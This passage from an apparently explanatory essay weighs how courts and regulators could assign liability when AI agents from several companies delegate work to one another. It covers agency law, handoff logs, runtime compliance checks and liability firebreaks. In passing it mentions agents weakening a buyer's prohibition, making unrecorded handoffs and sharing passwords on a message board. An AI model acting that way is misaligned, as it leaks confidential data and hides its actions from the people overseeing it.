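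| Company 1 | Build logging into A, keep the logs it controls, agree terms with company 2 | Cannot blame A's autonomy; can point to companies 2 and 3 | Log A, A1 and the handoff to B |
| Company 2 | Give company 1 the access they agreed on | Cannot blame B's autonomy; can point to the others | Log B and the handoff to C |
| Company 3 | Unclear, as company 1 does not know about C | Cannot blame C's autonomy; can dispute causation | Log C and its calls to T |
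| Company 4 | Unclear, as company 1 does not know about T | Outside the law if it used no AI | Customers may ask for logs |

### Component parts, employers and joint wrongdoers

When no statute specifies who is liable, a court applies older doctrines. Srinivasan argues that three of them are poorly suited to chains of agents.

Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it helped to combine the parts, so a court looks for the assembler. Srinivasan points out that the doctrine assumes somebody chose the parts beforehand. Company 1 never specified B or C, and A did the assembling while the job was running. Company 1 is arguably still the assembler of A and B, because it built A to find partners, but that argument is weaker for C, which B selected.

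Employer liability, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*, makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The employer can be liable even for acts it never approved individually, if they fall within the scope of the job. Srinivasan therefore overstates the requirement in writing that a principal must have authorised the specific actions, and that no such principal exists once agents delegate across companies. The bigger obstacles are that an AI agent is not an employee and that company 2 looks like an independent contractor, whose wrongs the hiring company does not usually answer for.

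The rules on joint wrongdoers allow a court to hold several parties liable for the same harm, but the buyer must show that each contributed to it. Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of the instructions and data that passed at each handoff. C's log of six unlabelled events, for example, would not help a court decide which customer's job the public link belonged to. A matching file hash could give the buyer substantial evidence against company 3 even without that company's log.

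### The principal's consent to a subagent

Agency law has long dealt with delegated work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules. Under these rules, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

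An agent generally may not appoint a subagent, but Kolt describes two exceptions. The first applies when the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents. The second applies in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

Only people and organisations can be agents in this legal sense, so the rule would apply to the companies rather than to their software. If the buyer accepted terms that allowed A to use outside services, company 1 could reasonably believe that the buyer consented to company 2. Company 1 would then answer to the buyer for company 2's conduct. The wording of the terms would determine whether the consent extended to company 3. The emergency exception would rarely apply, because translating a supplier document can wait, and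 the A2A protocol lets B pause its task and pass a question back towards the buyer.

The rule is attractive to the buyer, who could hold company 1 responsible for a subagent without a contract with that subagent. But the Restatement also recognises that it is often unclear whether someone is a subagent or merely sells a service. The rule does not apply to company 2 if it only sells data.

Kolt leaves open whether an AI subagent should disclose information only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. A duty to tell the principal would have revealed C to the buyer during the job. Kolt expects agency law to help with such questions, but not to resolve them completely.

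### A duty to record every handoff

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents. Each record would state which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. A common identity standard would let others verify which developer built an agent.

In the supplier case, these records would name C and preserve the text of A's instruction to B, so an investigator could see whether A had turned the buyer's prohibition into a preference. Company 2 could no longer explain a missing entry by saying that A2A makes such records optional.

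However, the proposal names the wrong party, because a developer may have no connection with the running agent. If company 3 built C on open-source software, the record could lead to a group of volunteers who have never seen company 3's logs. The law should also require the record to identify the operator and the instance. NIST's concept paper on agent identity imposes no such duty.

A company could build the duty into its software. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes translating legal obligations into checks that run while an agent works. Each rule states its legal source, the condition to test, when to test it and what to do if the check fails. The software tests hard rules before or during an action and softer limits during or after it, and sends other cases to a person. For company 2, a hard rule might be that B cannot send anything to C until the handoff record exists.

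Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points. The software allowed no violations of hard rules when its conditions were exact, but violations rose as the checks became less reliable. The simulation does not show how well lawyers and engineers would translate an actual statute. Besanson also stresses that the design alone does not make a system compliant.

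A legal duty would not by itself expose an unrecorded handoff from C to E, the agent at a fifth company. A regulator could fine company 3 only after learning about E from somebody else. Mandatory record-keeping would work best on companies that are careless or want to save on storage, and least well on those with something to hide. Requiring more detailed records would also give companies more confidential material to protect.

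### Assigning liability without the full record

Other proposals would assign responsibility even if nobody can see the whole structure. Srinivasan suggests, as one option, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the first, coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The buyer would claim against company 1, and company 1 would have to show why it should not pay.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since software cannot pay damages, the liability would fall on its operator.

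Suppose A reaches a firebreak before it contacts B. If company 1 accepts liability, the buyer can claim from company 1 whether the leak came from B, C or the unrecorded agent E. No recording duty gives the buyer that protection. If company 1 declines, A has to ask the buyer before continuing, so the buyer learns about B and can remove the confidential file from the folder or cancel the handoff.

If agents stop to ask the buyer for approval, the buyer may approve without thinking, as NIST warned. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a person in the chain just to take the blame for something they could not control. A buyer who clicks "allow" at every handoff might end up responsible for C without learning anything useful about it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as publishing a file, and less friction for routine work.

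A company can estimate the cost of its liability without knowing which agent will fail. Suppose one report in 10,000 leads to a leak, and each leak costs the customer $200,000. The expected cost is 0.0001 × $200,000 = $20 per report, which company 1 could add to its price or use to buy insurance. But it needs some record of past jobs to estimate the leak rate. If a leak occurs and company 1 has only $50,000 and no insurance, the customer still loses $150,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent taking on work should deposit a financial stake before it starts, which would at least set some money aside.

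Liability rules can also lead companies to keep records that no law requires. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain of contracts in which A recovers its losses from B, and B from C. Company 1 would need evidence against company 2, and company 2 against company 3. A company that could not prove its claim would bear the loss, so each would have reason to demand signed records from the next. The presumption has a similar effect, because company 1 needs evidence to rebut it. Under a firebreak, by contrast, company 1 must pay the buyer even if it can prove that C was at fault.

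These rules would also affect which agents get work. If company 1 has to answer for the whole chain, it may restrict A to a few partners it knows well. That would protect confidential files, but a new translation company might never get its first job.

Neither the presumption nor the firebreak works well when agents coordinate without delegating. If agents from several companies share passwords on a message board, there may be no first agent and no handoff at which to stop. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran all the agents, so this problem did not arise.

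For the buyer, the main weakness of both is that compensation does not remove a file from the internet. Company 1 could pay in full without finding out that C still has a copy. When money can repair the harm, as when a mistranslated certificate delays an order, making company 1 liable is probably better than requiring a detailed log of every handoff, because the buyer gets paid without an investigation. Confidential files need a recording duty as well as liability. That duty could cover only the operator, the instance, the parent delegation and the file hashes, and it should apply before the files leave the first company.
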